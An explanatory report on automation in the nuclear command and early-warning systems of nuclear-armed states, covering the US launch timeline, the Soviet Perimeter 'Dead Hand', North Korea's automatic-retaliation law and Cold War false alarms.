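# Automation in other states' nuclear deterrents: what nuclear-armed states need to know about one another

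## What is automated in a nuclear deterrent, and what a rival needs to know about it

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states can make that threat: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. To make it believable, a state needs warheads; aircraft, missiles and submarines to carry them; sensors that warn of an attack; intelligence about its opponents; a way for leaders to reach their forces; and conventional forces that protect all of this or threaten the other side's equivalents. Together these make up the state's nuclear deterrence architecture. One part of it is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which a government orders the use of nuclear weapons, releases them or holds them back. American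 NC3 alone consists of some 250 ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

Machines have done part of the work of nuclear deterrence since the Cold War. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2024), lists missile warning, the transmission of launch orders, and the targeting and guidance of missiles among the jobs that software already does. It also says that public information on what governments plan to add is severely limited because nuclear programmes are secret. Each nuclear-armed state therefore plans around rivals' machines that it has never seen at work, and in a crisis it would act on its beliefs about them, even if they were wrong.

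### Second strike and the always/never dilemma

Second strike is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce is attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who could first destroy the second strike with a counterforce attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 definition, under which a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back.

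Crisis stability is the same idea applied to a confrontation, where it means that neither side gains by firing first. It depends on what each government believes. Suppose state A thinks its missiles would not survive an attack by state B. A then has a reason to fire at the first sign of trouble, and B, if it guesses this, has a reason to fire sooner, even if neither wants a war. A could instead rely on launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land, but then everyone's safety depends on the sensors. Because beliefs matter so much, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command, or considering reducing human oversight, could itself be destabilising.

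Anyone who runs a nuclear force also has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and they must never launch or explode otherwise. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that meeting both sides of this "always/never" dilemma is effectively impossible. Every lock, code and second officer helps with "never" but makes "always" harder, by adding a delay or another way for a genuine order to fail. Software that passes an order along in seconds gives leaders more minutes to think beforehand, but leaves fewer steps at which somebody might catch a mistake. The former missile launch officer Bruce Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, mentions one such mistake, made during an exercise, when US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, retransmitted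 a practice launch order as a real one.

Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their second-strike capability to accept riskier automation than states that feel secure. They infer this from incentives, and there are too few known cases to test it properly. If they are right, a state that builds better counterforce weapons also pushes its rival towards riskier automation that it would rather the rival avoided.

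### An attack, minute by minute

Public accounts of how a nuclear attack would unfold are most detailed for the United States. Blair laid out the sequence of events for a Russian attack with land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), assuming the US president chooses to launch on warning.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Event | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust and send the data to warning centres | Machines |
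| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America | People, working from processed sensor data |
| 4–10 | At medium or high confidence, officers contact the president and any advisers they can reach, then brief on the threat and the options | People |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted impact areas | Machines, with warning teams confirming |
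| 10–17 | The president deliberates | People |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code; the Pentagon's command centre sends the order | People, over automated networks |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, set targets and unlock the missiles | People, with launch computers |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos in a pre-programmed five-minute sequence | Machines |
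| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire | People and machines |
| 50–60 | American warheads strike Russia | Machines |

In the American system, machines do almost all of the detection. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how satellite sensors pick up the heat of the rocket engines, and ground stations process the signal and pass it to three command centres. Five large radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, track the missiles and can find them about ten minutes after launch. The United States compares the two kinds of sensor because a fault that mimics a missile's heat is unlikely to produce a matching radar echo, but a president in a hurry could still decide how to respond before the radars had reported anything.

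In the alerting stage, computers deliver the data, warning teams attach a level of confidence to it, and officers decide how fast to bring in the president. The launch order is reportedly only about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, and the codes that prove it genuine and unlock the weapons. The Pentagon's command centre could send it within a minute. Automated networks have carried such orders for decades. Horowitz and colleagues describe an American network from 1968 that a person had to start, but that could deliver the message even if an attack then destroyed the command centres.

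American missiles reportedly point at the open ocean in peacetime and can receive wartime targets in about ten seconds. Two officers in each underground launch centre then turn their keys. According to Knight-Boyle, five such crews serve a squadron of fifty missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire them. After launch, the missiles steer themselves, and nobody can recall or disarm them.

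Estimates of how long the president has to think vary. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes after the first briefing. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimates of less than ten, and NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, allows two or three at best. The estimates probably differ because they reserve different amounts of the half hour for confirming that the attack is real. All of them leave hardly any slack. In Blair's sequence, the last American ICBM leaves its silo at about the time the first Russian warhead lands.

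Submarine-launched missiles leave less time for a decision. Fired from close to the US coast, they might arrive in about fifteen minutes, while the president, on Blair's schedule, would still be deliberating. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that the submarine-launched ballistic missiles of their day, flown on a flattened path, could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away in roughly the time the bombers need to escape. Attacking silos this way would have required a warhead that could manoeuvre.

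Submarines also give a state the best reason not to rush its response. The Congressional Research Service notes that American submarines might survive an attack on US territory and that bombers can take off early in a crisis, so a president could delay the response. Defenders of prompt launch argue that no president is likely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. Critics answer that the United States has received false warnings before, and that acting on one within half an hour would have started a nuclear war. A state with few submarines, or with submarines that are easy to track, has less freedom to wait.

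### Kinds of machine

People use "automated" and "autonomous" loosely, often for the same equipment. An automated system follows fixed rules, so the same input gives the same output. An autonomous system chooses its own actions in conditions its makers did not spell out. MCDC's *Policy Guidance*, which a multinational military group wrote in 2013–14, makes much the same distinction. It describes automatic functions as needing fixed inputs, rules and outputs, and autonomy as allowing a system to reach its goals in unpredictable surroundings.

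Governments have not agreed on where to draw that line. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a UK parliamentary committee that the United States calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The British definition required much more, including an understanding of "higher-level intent". Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, objected that machines might never meet this standard, and noted that the Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the doctrine containing it. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, experts also disagree about which label fits some systems. Two governments could therefore honestly assure each other that they had no autonomous nuclear systems and mean different things.

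In rule-based software, engineers write the rules as if-then instructions. In machine learning, an algorithm extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and the finished program applies them to new cases. SIPRI describes rule-based systems as predictable and transparent but in need of constant updating, because they handle unforeseen situations badly. Machine-learning systems are better at handling untidy material such as photographs or underwater sound, but their output is hard to trace back to a cause, and an opponent can mislead them by tampering with the training data or feeding them doctored inputs.

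A system can use machine learning without being autonomous. A program trained to label satellite images takes no action, and if its owners stop adjusting it, it may well give the same picture the same label every time. But it has no list of rules that anyone could read. A rival who obtained the manual for a rule-based warning system could work out roughly what the system would do, whereas even the owners of a learned system may be unsure what it would do.

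Most of the systems known to operate inside NC3 are of the older, rule-based kind. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 or its formal decision procedures. But Shanahan considers it all but certain that AI will enter the neighbouring intelligence, surveillance and conventional systems, and warns that leaders might not know that it had shaped the information they were looking at.

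### What "human in the loop" can mean

A human is in the loop when the machine cannot take the critical step until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. A human is out of the loop when the machine acts without supervision, at least for a time. Official pledges of human control over nuclear weapons usually use the phrase "in the loop", which can describe a wider range of arrangements than it seems to.

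In 2003, early in the Iraq war, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Both times a human had the final say over firing, but the automated radar gave wrong signals and the operators believed them. Army investigators found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, throughout the Patriot force. Horowitz and colleagues write that the force had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

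American missile crews are also in the loop, since no missile launches until they turn their keys, but they receive a valid-looking order with, as Knight-Boyle puts it, effectively no context for it. Two votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would still go if six of a squadron's ten officers refused. The phrase "human in the loop" also describes the president, with advisers on the line, and the Soviet Perimeter system, in which, by former officers' accounts, the last decision could pass to a few duty officers in a bunker. A rival who is told only that there is a human in the loop learns very little about what that person knows or how long he or she has to decide.

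### Five questions

Unwanted escalation can be accidental or inadvertent. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, human error or loss of control. For example, Russian missiles reportedly revert to their wartime targets in the United States if they launch without a flight plan, so a single unauthorised launch could begin a war. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act whose effect on the opponent was misjudged. For example, one side might jam a satellite to protect its conventional bombers, not knowing that the other side's nuclear warning system relies on the same satellite. The other side could then mistake the loss of signal for the start of a nuclear attack. A state can reduce the risk of accidents with better locks and engineering in its own systems, but these would not prevent the satellite case, in which every machine works as designed and one side doesn't know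 enough about its rival's system.

What a rival would have to know, about any automated system in another state's deterrent, comes down to five things.

1. What triggers it? It might respond to the heat of a rocket, to a nuclear explosion, to silence from the leadership, or only to a person's command. A rival that gets this wrong may set the system off with an act that it thought harmless.
2. When is it switched on? Some systems run every day and others wait for a crisis, so a rival that takes a live system for a dormant one will run risks that it would otherwise have avoided.
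3. Who can stop it, and in how much time? If a rival counts on an hour and the people in charge have four minutes, its explanation over the hotline will come too late.
4. What does it do when communications fail? It could hold fire, carry on with the last order or pass authority to someone else, and in the last two cases an attack on the opponent's communications, meant to prevent a launch, might cause one.
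5. What could fool it? A rival that does not know this cannot keep its own tests, exercises and satellite launches from looking like an attack.

A state has good reasons not to answer a rival's questions about its system. An attacker who knew what would fool a warning system would also know how to blind it, and could decide whom to kill first if it knew who can stop a launch. Some answers are less dangerous to disclose. For example, a state could reveal that a system stays off in peacetime without helping an attacker much, though a rival would still have to believe it.

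Outsiders are trying to work out how China's early-warning system operates. The system is meant to let China strike back before an enemy's warheads explode. Andrew Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power, says it takes 90 seconds to detect an ICBM and three to four minutes to issue an alert, which is close to the American pace. The sensors are infrared satellites and large radars, but it is much less clear what would fool them.

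Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, reviewed Chinese military and technical writing and found a strong interest in merging data from different sensors into a single automated assessment. Merging is faster and still works when one sensor fails, but an officer who sees only the merged result may no longer be able to tell whether two independent sensors agreed. Richter and Tom think it likely that China lacks a firm two-sensor rule, and unlikely that it maintains automated retaliation. They caution that outsiders cannot be very confident about the two-sensor rule. This caution is justified because journal articles are better evidence of what Chinese engineers are studying than of what the rocket force has installed.

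## Automatic retaliation if the leadership is killed

The idea of automated retaliation, which Richter and Tom think China has probably not adopted, comes from the fear of a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. A state can protect its missiles by burying them or sending them to sea, but the surviving missiles are useless if nobody with authority is left to order a launch. Soviet officials had reason to expect such a strike. Presidential Directive 59, an American statement of nuclear strategy from 1980, reportedly called for early attacks on Soviet leaders and command posts. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, thought the Pershing II missiles in Europe could only have been aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. He said this in an interview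 published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study for the Pentagon.

One remedy is to authorize other people in advance to launch. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a *New York Times* opinion piece, Blair (1993) wrote that American commanders had held such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They could use it if they lost touch with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair presumed that the arrangement was still in force in 1993. The drawback is that more people can start a nuclear war, and somebody has to decide how far down the ranks the authority goes. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast discussion, the host Jordan Schneider wondered whether it would end with a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany.

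Britain uses sealed orders, the "letters of last resort". A new prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. By most accounts the prime minister can order retaliation, forbid it, leave the choice to the commander or put the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so a rival can never learn what they contained. The prime minister has full authority to decide but must do so before the attack, knowing nothing about it. A general with delegated authority would know more about the attack but have a weaker claim to decide.

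Neither arrangement helps if the order cannot reach the missiles, so states also build back-up transmitters that are hard to destroy. They can also let machines check whether an attack has happened and whether anyone in charge is still alive. In the extreme case, a machine would order the launch as well. The Soviet system Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, combined delegation, a back-up transmitter and automatic checks, but people still disagree about whether it could also order a launch itself.

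### How Perimeter worked

Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter in 1974, and it entered service in 1985, according to *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot that relies on *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers and engineers who talked about it after 1990, and their accounts differ.

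Soviet leaders had to switch on the system for retaliating if they were killed. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet launch network physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the warning system reported an attack, the General Staff's duty officer would set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals. This connected the links that a later launch order would need and gave a reserve command post permission to issue that order itself under certain conditions. The leaders could send the preliminary command on fairly weak evidence because it did not launch anything.

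Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines in 1992 that the system was off and would be switched on only in a crisis. But "crisis" could be interpreted broadly. Kataev, who took part in the same conversation, said the Central Committee's defence department had regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and had put staff on night duty.

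Once active, the system watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory with sensors for light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure. If it detected one, it checked whether the leadership had survived. Horowitz and colleagues describe a test for contact with the General Staff. In Podvig's stricter version, the reserve post had to establish the loss of both the political leadership and the General Staff's central command post. If a bomb destroyed the General Staff's headquarters while the General Secretary was safe elsewhere, only the first test would count this as decapitation.

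According to Horowitz and colleagues, the system would then wait between 15 minutes and an hour, during which an order to halt would stop the process. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, instead describes the wait as part of an early design in which the command rockets would have launched by themselves when the time ran out. The Soviets rejected that design because they might have been unable to stop the process once it had begun. It is therefore uncertain whether the system they deployed had a timer.

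If nobody halted the process, launch authority passed to duty officers in a deep bunker. Beudot, following Hoffman, says there were three. They could fire the command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and unlock codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to the 2001 chapter. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

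Blair described a test of 13 November 1984 in which the General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent an activation message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable in them.

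### Did people make the last decision?

Korobushin told Hines that the system would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button, even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer whom Hines interviewed nine months later, said that his team had designed the sensor trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then turned it down, and nobody built it. According to Hines and colleagues, Korobushin was the adviser who persuaded Akhromeev to reject it.

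Andrian Danilevich, a general who advised successive chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine, nearly gave both versions in one conversation. He first described a missile that would signal the launch after seismic readings had shown a massive attack. Later he told Hines and colleagues that the Soviets had considered full automation and rejected it because it could start a nuclear war by accident.

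These are memories, and the men who shared them may have had reasons to exaggerate or play down what they had built. A memo from 1985, published in part in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), is better evidence. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that planners were neglecting a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders could activate in a crisis, after notifying the adversary. An official in his position is unlikely to have asked for something that already existed. The memo isn't evidence of what happened after 1985, but Podvig (2025) concludes from Soviet documents that the command system never operated in this mode.

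Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the command rockets alone and says that they have no automatic response. Others use the name for the whole arrangement, including the sensors and the bunker. "Automatic" also fairly describes the final stage, in which silo missiles could launch without their crews, regardless of who fired the command rockets.

So people very probably did make the last decision, but it is harder to tell how much choice they had. In Blair's 1993 account, a small team was needed only for "certain mechanical procedures". Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had helped to build Perimeter, saw the officers as a last chance to refuse. Beudot quotes him asking what the point of retaliating would be "if half the globe is already wiped out". Hoffman thought that well-drilled officers would naturally push the button. Podvig says it is unknown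 how much freedom they had. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, notes that they would see reports of a nuclear explosion and dead communication lines, and not much else. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had the final say and trusted their system.

### Did it make Soviet leaders less likely to fire by mistake?

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, so deterring American leaders can hardly have been its main purpose. Former officers say it was meant to calm their own side. Without Perimeter, a Soviet leader whose radar showed what might be a few incoming missiles would have to either fire on evidence that might be false, or wait and risk dying before giving the order. With Perimeter, the leader could turn it on and wait. If the alarm was false, the system would stand down. If the attack was real and killed the leader, someone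 else would retaliate. Yarynich gave this explanation to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who reported it in *Wired* (2009). Blair, a critic of the system, agreed that by relieving the pressure on leaders it had in a sense "made everyone safer", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009).

The leaders seem to have felt the pressure. Danilevich recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country until 1982, trembled when he had to make a decision about nuclear weapons in an exercise.

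But Perimeter protected only the order to retaliate, not the missiles, so a leader who expected most of the missiles to die in their silos would still have had a reason to fire early. Witnesses disagree again about whether Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive. Podvig writes that from around 1970 the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If that is right, the leaders already meant to wait, and Perimeter helped to make the plan workable. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their systems to ride out an attack and therefore preferred to strike first. Korobushin said that the main aim had been to launch as soon as sensors detected American missiles, and that an order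 could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. If either is right, Perimeter cannot have removed much of the pressure to fire early.

No leader is known to have switched Perimeter on and waited. The nearest thing to a test came in January 1995, when Russian radar operators could not identify a Norwegian research rocket. President Boris Yeltsin and his advisers held an emergency conference, and according to the Federation of American Scientists page *Strategic Command and Control*, they recognised the mistake perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. Russian officials called such accounts overblown. If the account is accurate, Russia's leaders were still working against a deadline even though their government had had Perimeter for ten years.

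Activating the system also creates a new risk. Barrett imagines a crisis in which Russia has switched on Perimeter and its communication lines are already failing under heavy traffic and cyberattacks. Terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Washington and, two minutes later, another in Moscow. The officer in the bunker feels the blast, sees the console register a nuclear explosion and finds the lines to headquarters dead. The officer has about an hour to decide whether to retaliate, and nobody can pass on the news that Washington has been hit too.

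Barrett also considers meteors, citing an estimate that about once a year an asteroid explodes somewhere in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT. If the sensors covered the area within 100 kilometres of Moscow, such an explosion would happen there roughly once in 16,000 years, and it would also have to coincide with a crisis and a breakdown in communications. A bomb from terrorists or a third country is a more serious worry, because whoever set it off might attack communications at the same time.

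Perimeter could lower the risk of firing on a false warning if the leaders trusted it and rarely switched it on, and if enough missiles would survive. No public evidence shows that it ever changed a decision.

### The American systems

The United States had its own command rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. These were Minuteman missiles that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and would have broadcast launch orders to American forces after an attack. Danilevich told Hines that the Americans had this system first and that the Soviets had built the same type. Hines objected that someone had to push a button to launch the American rocket, and Danilevich agreed.

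The two systems differed more in what received the launch order. The American rockets broadcast it to crews, who still had to carry it out, whereas the Soviet rockets could launch silo missiles directly. The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted this contrast in its coverage of the attempted coup in Moscow that August. According to the newspaper, the Soviet designers had become infatuated with automation and had enabled the top leaders to bypass the entire chain of command.

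The Strategic Air Command's 1968 message network also needed a person to start it. In both American systems, automation carried out a decision that a person had already made. Perimeter's sensors and contact checks came before the last human decision and helped determine who would make it. Instead of such sensors and checks, the United States relied on commanders with delegated authority.

A back-up system can alarm a rival even if it only transmits launch orders. Korobushin believed that American flying command posts used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. He listed these command posts, along with new missiles, among the American actions that had made a surprise attack seem imminent in the early 1980s.

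### Perimeter today

In 1993 Blair wrote that Russia was spending heavily on modernising the system and keeping it on alert. By 2009 experts disagreed about its status. Hoffman told ABC News of signs that the Russians had begun to shut parts of it down, while Blair thought it was essentially unchanged. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on duty. The former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" in a public quarrel with Donald Trump in 2025, but this is not evidence about the equipment. Podvig thinks Russian command procedures may have changed in some respects since Soviet times, but that the basics are probably the same. Russia most likely still has some form of Perimeter, but there is no public information on whether it has changed the sensors, the conditions or the officers'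 instructions.

### North Korea's law

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces that gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the law also says that if an attack by hostile forces puts the command and control system "in danger", a nuclear strike shall follow "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. The military news site We Are The Mighty quotes more of the clause, which names the targets as the hostile forces, "including the starting point of provocation and the command". North Korea is therefore threatening to strike the enemy's command if its own is attacked.

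Sole authority and automatic launch are hard to reconcile, unless "automatically" means that people are under orders to launch. Ankit Panda, an expert on North Korea's nuclear forces, offered such a reading in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, saying that a senior official may have the task of authorising a strike if Kim is killed. That would make the law closer to American delegation of launch authority than to a dead hand. Nobody has published evidence of North Korean sensors or command rockets like the Soviet ones.

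Several news outlets, relying on a South Korean intelligence briefing, reported in May 2026 that North Korea had gone further and written an automatic strike into its constitution. Parliament had revised the constitution that March, soon after American and Israeli strikes on Tehran killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the reports treated the killing as the cause. However, the clause quoted in Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* is Article 3 of the nuclear forces law, and its wording is almost the same as in 2022. When North Korea posted the constitution online in November, Cole (2026), in the *Newsweek* report *North Korea drops new constitution*, listed stronger authority for Kim over the nuclear forces among the main changes, which is different from automatic launch. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire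 : comment l'assassinat de Khamenei a poussé Kim Jong-un dans ses retranchements* (2026), South Korean intelligence did not specify whether any technical trigger was in operation. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea cited in that article, thinks that some such arrangement probably existed informally before, but that the constitution would make an officer feel legally bound to retaliate.

### Attacking a command post without knowing

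The table sets out how far the evidence answers a rival's five questions about the two cases.

| Question | Perimeter | North Korea's 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Advance permission, a nuclear explosion on national territory and lost contact with the leadership | An attack that puts nuclear command "in danger" |
| When is it switched on? | In a crisis, by most accounts | In force since September 2022; no separate switch is known |
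| Who can stop it, and in how much time? | Surviving leaders, perhaps for 15 minutes to an hour; then the bunker officers, whose freedom to refuse is unknown | Kim while he can be reached; after that, unknown |
| What does it do when communications fail? | Treats silence as one of the conditions and passes authority down | Unknown; a designated official may take over |
| What could fool it? | A terrorist's or third country's bomb combined with a communications failure | Unknown; perhaps a cyberattack, or a conventional strike on a shared command post |

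If the United States had acted on Presidential Directive 59 in 1985 and attacked Moscow, expecting to paralyse the Soviet forces, its warheads would have met two of the three conditions, a nuclear explosion and the loss of contact with the leadership. The Soviet leaders would probably have met the third by giving advance permission as the crisis grew. Authority would then have passed to a few officers underground, with no government left to offer or accept a ceasefire. The attack would also have killed the people most likely to limit the war. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single missile, or even a single explosion. Danilevich said that, whatever they threatened in public, they would have met to discuss what to do. The Dead Hand, as Korobushin described it, could only launch everything that was left.

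A conventional attack on the same command posts would not have triggered Perimeter, because the sensors would have detected no nuclear explosion. But if the system was on and the leaders were dead or out of contact, a single nuclear explosion on Soviet soil would then have been enough to pass authority to the bunker. An attacker who did not know these conditions could not have known how close the attack had come to triggering the system.

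North Korea's threshold appears to be lower. Its law also permits nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. An American or South Korean commander might bomb a bunker believing that it controls artillery. If the bunker also serves the nuclear forces, North Korean officers could conclude that their command was in danger and that the law required them to fire. Knowing about the clause would help an attacker avoid this mistake if it also knew which bunkers serve the nuclear forces. But knowing about the clause could also tempt an attacker that had already decided on war to strike every launcher and command post at once, before anyone could retaliate.

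## Machine warning of attack and launch before impact

Perimeter was designed to respond to a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. A state that launches on warning fires before any explosion, so its leaders can rely only on the sensors, the software that interprets their data and the judgement of a few officers.

### From rocket exhaust to alert

Early-warning satellites detect the infrared light from a rocket's exhaust. Their main problem is that sunlight reflected from clouds can look much the same to a detector. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that engineers dealt with this by making the detectors respond only to narrow infrared bands, around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in the exhaust glow brightly in these bands, while the same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb reflected sunlight, so the missile stands out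 against a dark Earth. The atmosphere also hides the missile at first, so even at the shorter wavelength a satellite detects it only at a height of 10 to 15 kilometres, about a minute after launch.

The American satellites in service in 2000 swept a line of some 6,000 detectors across the Earth every ten seconds. Software removed the slowly changing background and dropped any signal below a set threshold. Computers then compared each remaining bright spot with the sweeps before and after it, since a missile would normally have moved in ten seconds and a sunlit cloud would not. If engineers lower the threshold, the system detects fainter missiles but also lets through more clouds.

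Ground radars can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, and satellites later raised this to between 25 and 30, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Radars, though, measure a missile's position and speed, so a computer can predict where it will land. Early in the flight, the prediction is a "fan" of possible impact points, which narrows as the radar continues to track the missile.

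In the American system, data from warning sensors goes to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the Cold War procedure. A signal from one kind of sensor led to a Missile Display Conference, a call in which officers checked it. If another kind of sensor confirmed the signal, they held a Threat Assessment Conference, and NORAD stated how confident it was. High confidence led to a Missile Attack Conference, which brought in the president. From 1977 to 1983 officers held about 1,000 display conferences and six threat assessment conferences. No attack conference is known to have taken place.

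In practice, the standard was looser. On 3 October 1979, a single radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, which the National Security Archive records was enough to prompt a Threat Assessment Conference. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. In the Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom recalls wondering how to use the four or five minutes that were left.

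Soviet software classified its alarms as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Podvig thinks that some alarms went straight to the General Staff, and that officers at lower command centres assessed them only afterwards.

### Five false alarms

A sunlit cloud can fool a satellite but not a radar, and the Moon can fool a radar but not a satellite.

On 5 October 1960, before the United States had warning satellites, its radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015). The radar was picking up echoes from the rising Moon. An attack made little sense while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York visiting the United Nations, and officers soon recognised the mistake. The 99.9 per cent can only have been based on the echoes, because the computer had no information about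 Khrushchev's visit.

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass attack, and the system automatically copied the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. A simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. In a memo to President Jimmy Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained how the alarm ended. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but neither the satellites nor the radars, which were working normally, had detected any. Officers at two other command centres noticed the mismatch within a minute because they received some sensor data directly. Brown wrote that a conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. According to a later collection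 from the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes, with 1,400 missiles on the screens, that an attack was under way. The two accounts conflict, and Brown was trying to reassure the president.

It is also unclear how close such an alarm came to reaching Carter. According to the former CIA director Robert Gates, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling the president to report 2,200 missiles when Odom phoned to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive dates this episode to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980.

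The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. A NORAD computer regularly sent other command centres the number of attacking missiles, normally a row of zeros. When the chip failed, 2s appeared among the zeros. On 3 June the screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon's screens later showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo to Carter, Brown wrote that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the same displays showed no signals from the sensors. The alert still lasted about half an hour. Engineers then added software to catch the error, but when it recurred on 6 June, the software missed it and the crews started their engines a second time.

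Brown worried that after repeated false alarms officers would ignore a real one. The command apparently changed its rules so that crews would stay put until NORAD reported medium or high confidence, or data arrived directly from the sensors. The evidence is a poorly legible talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). Such a rule prevents needless alerts but would leave bombers less time to escape a real attack.

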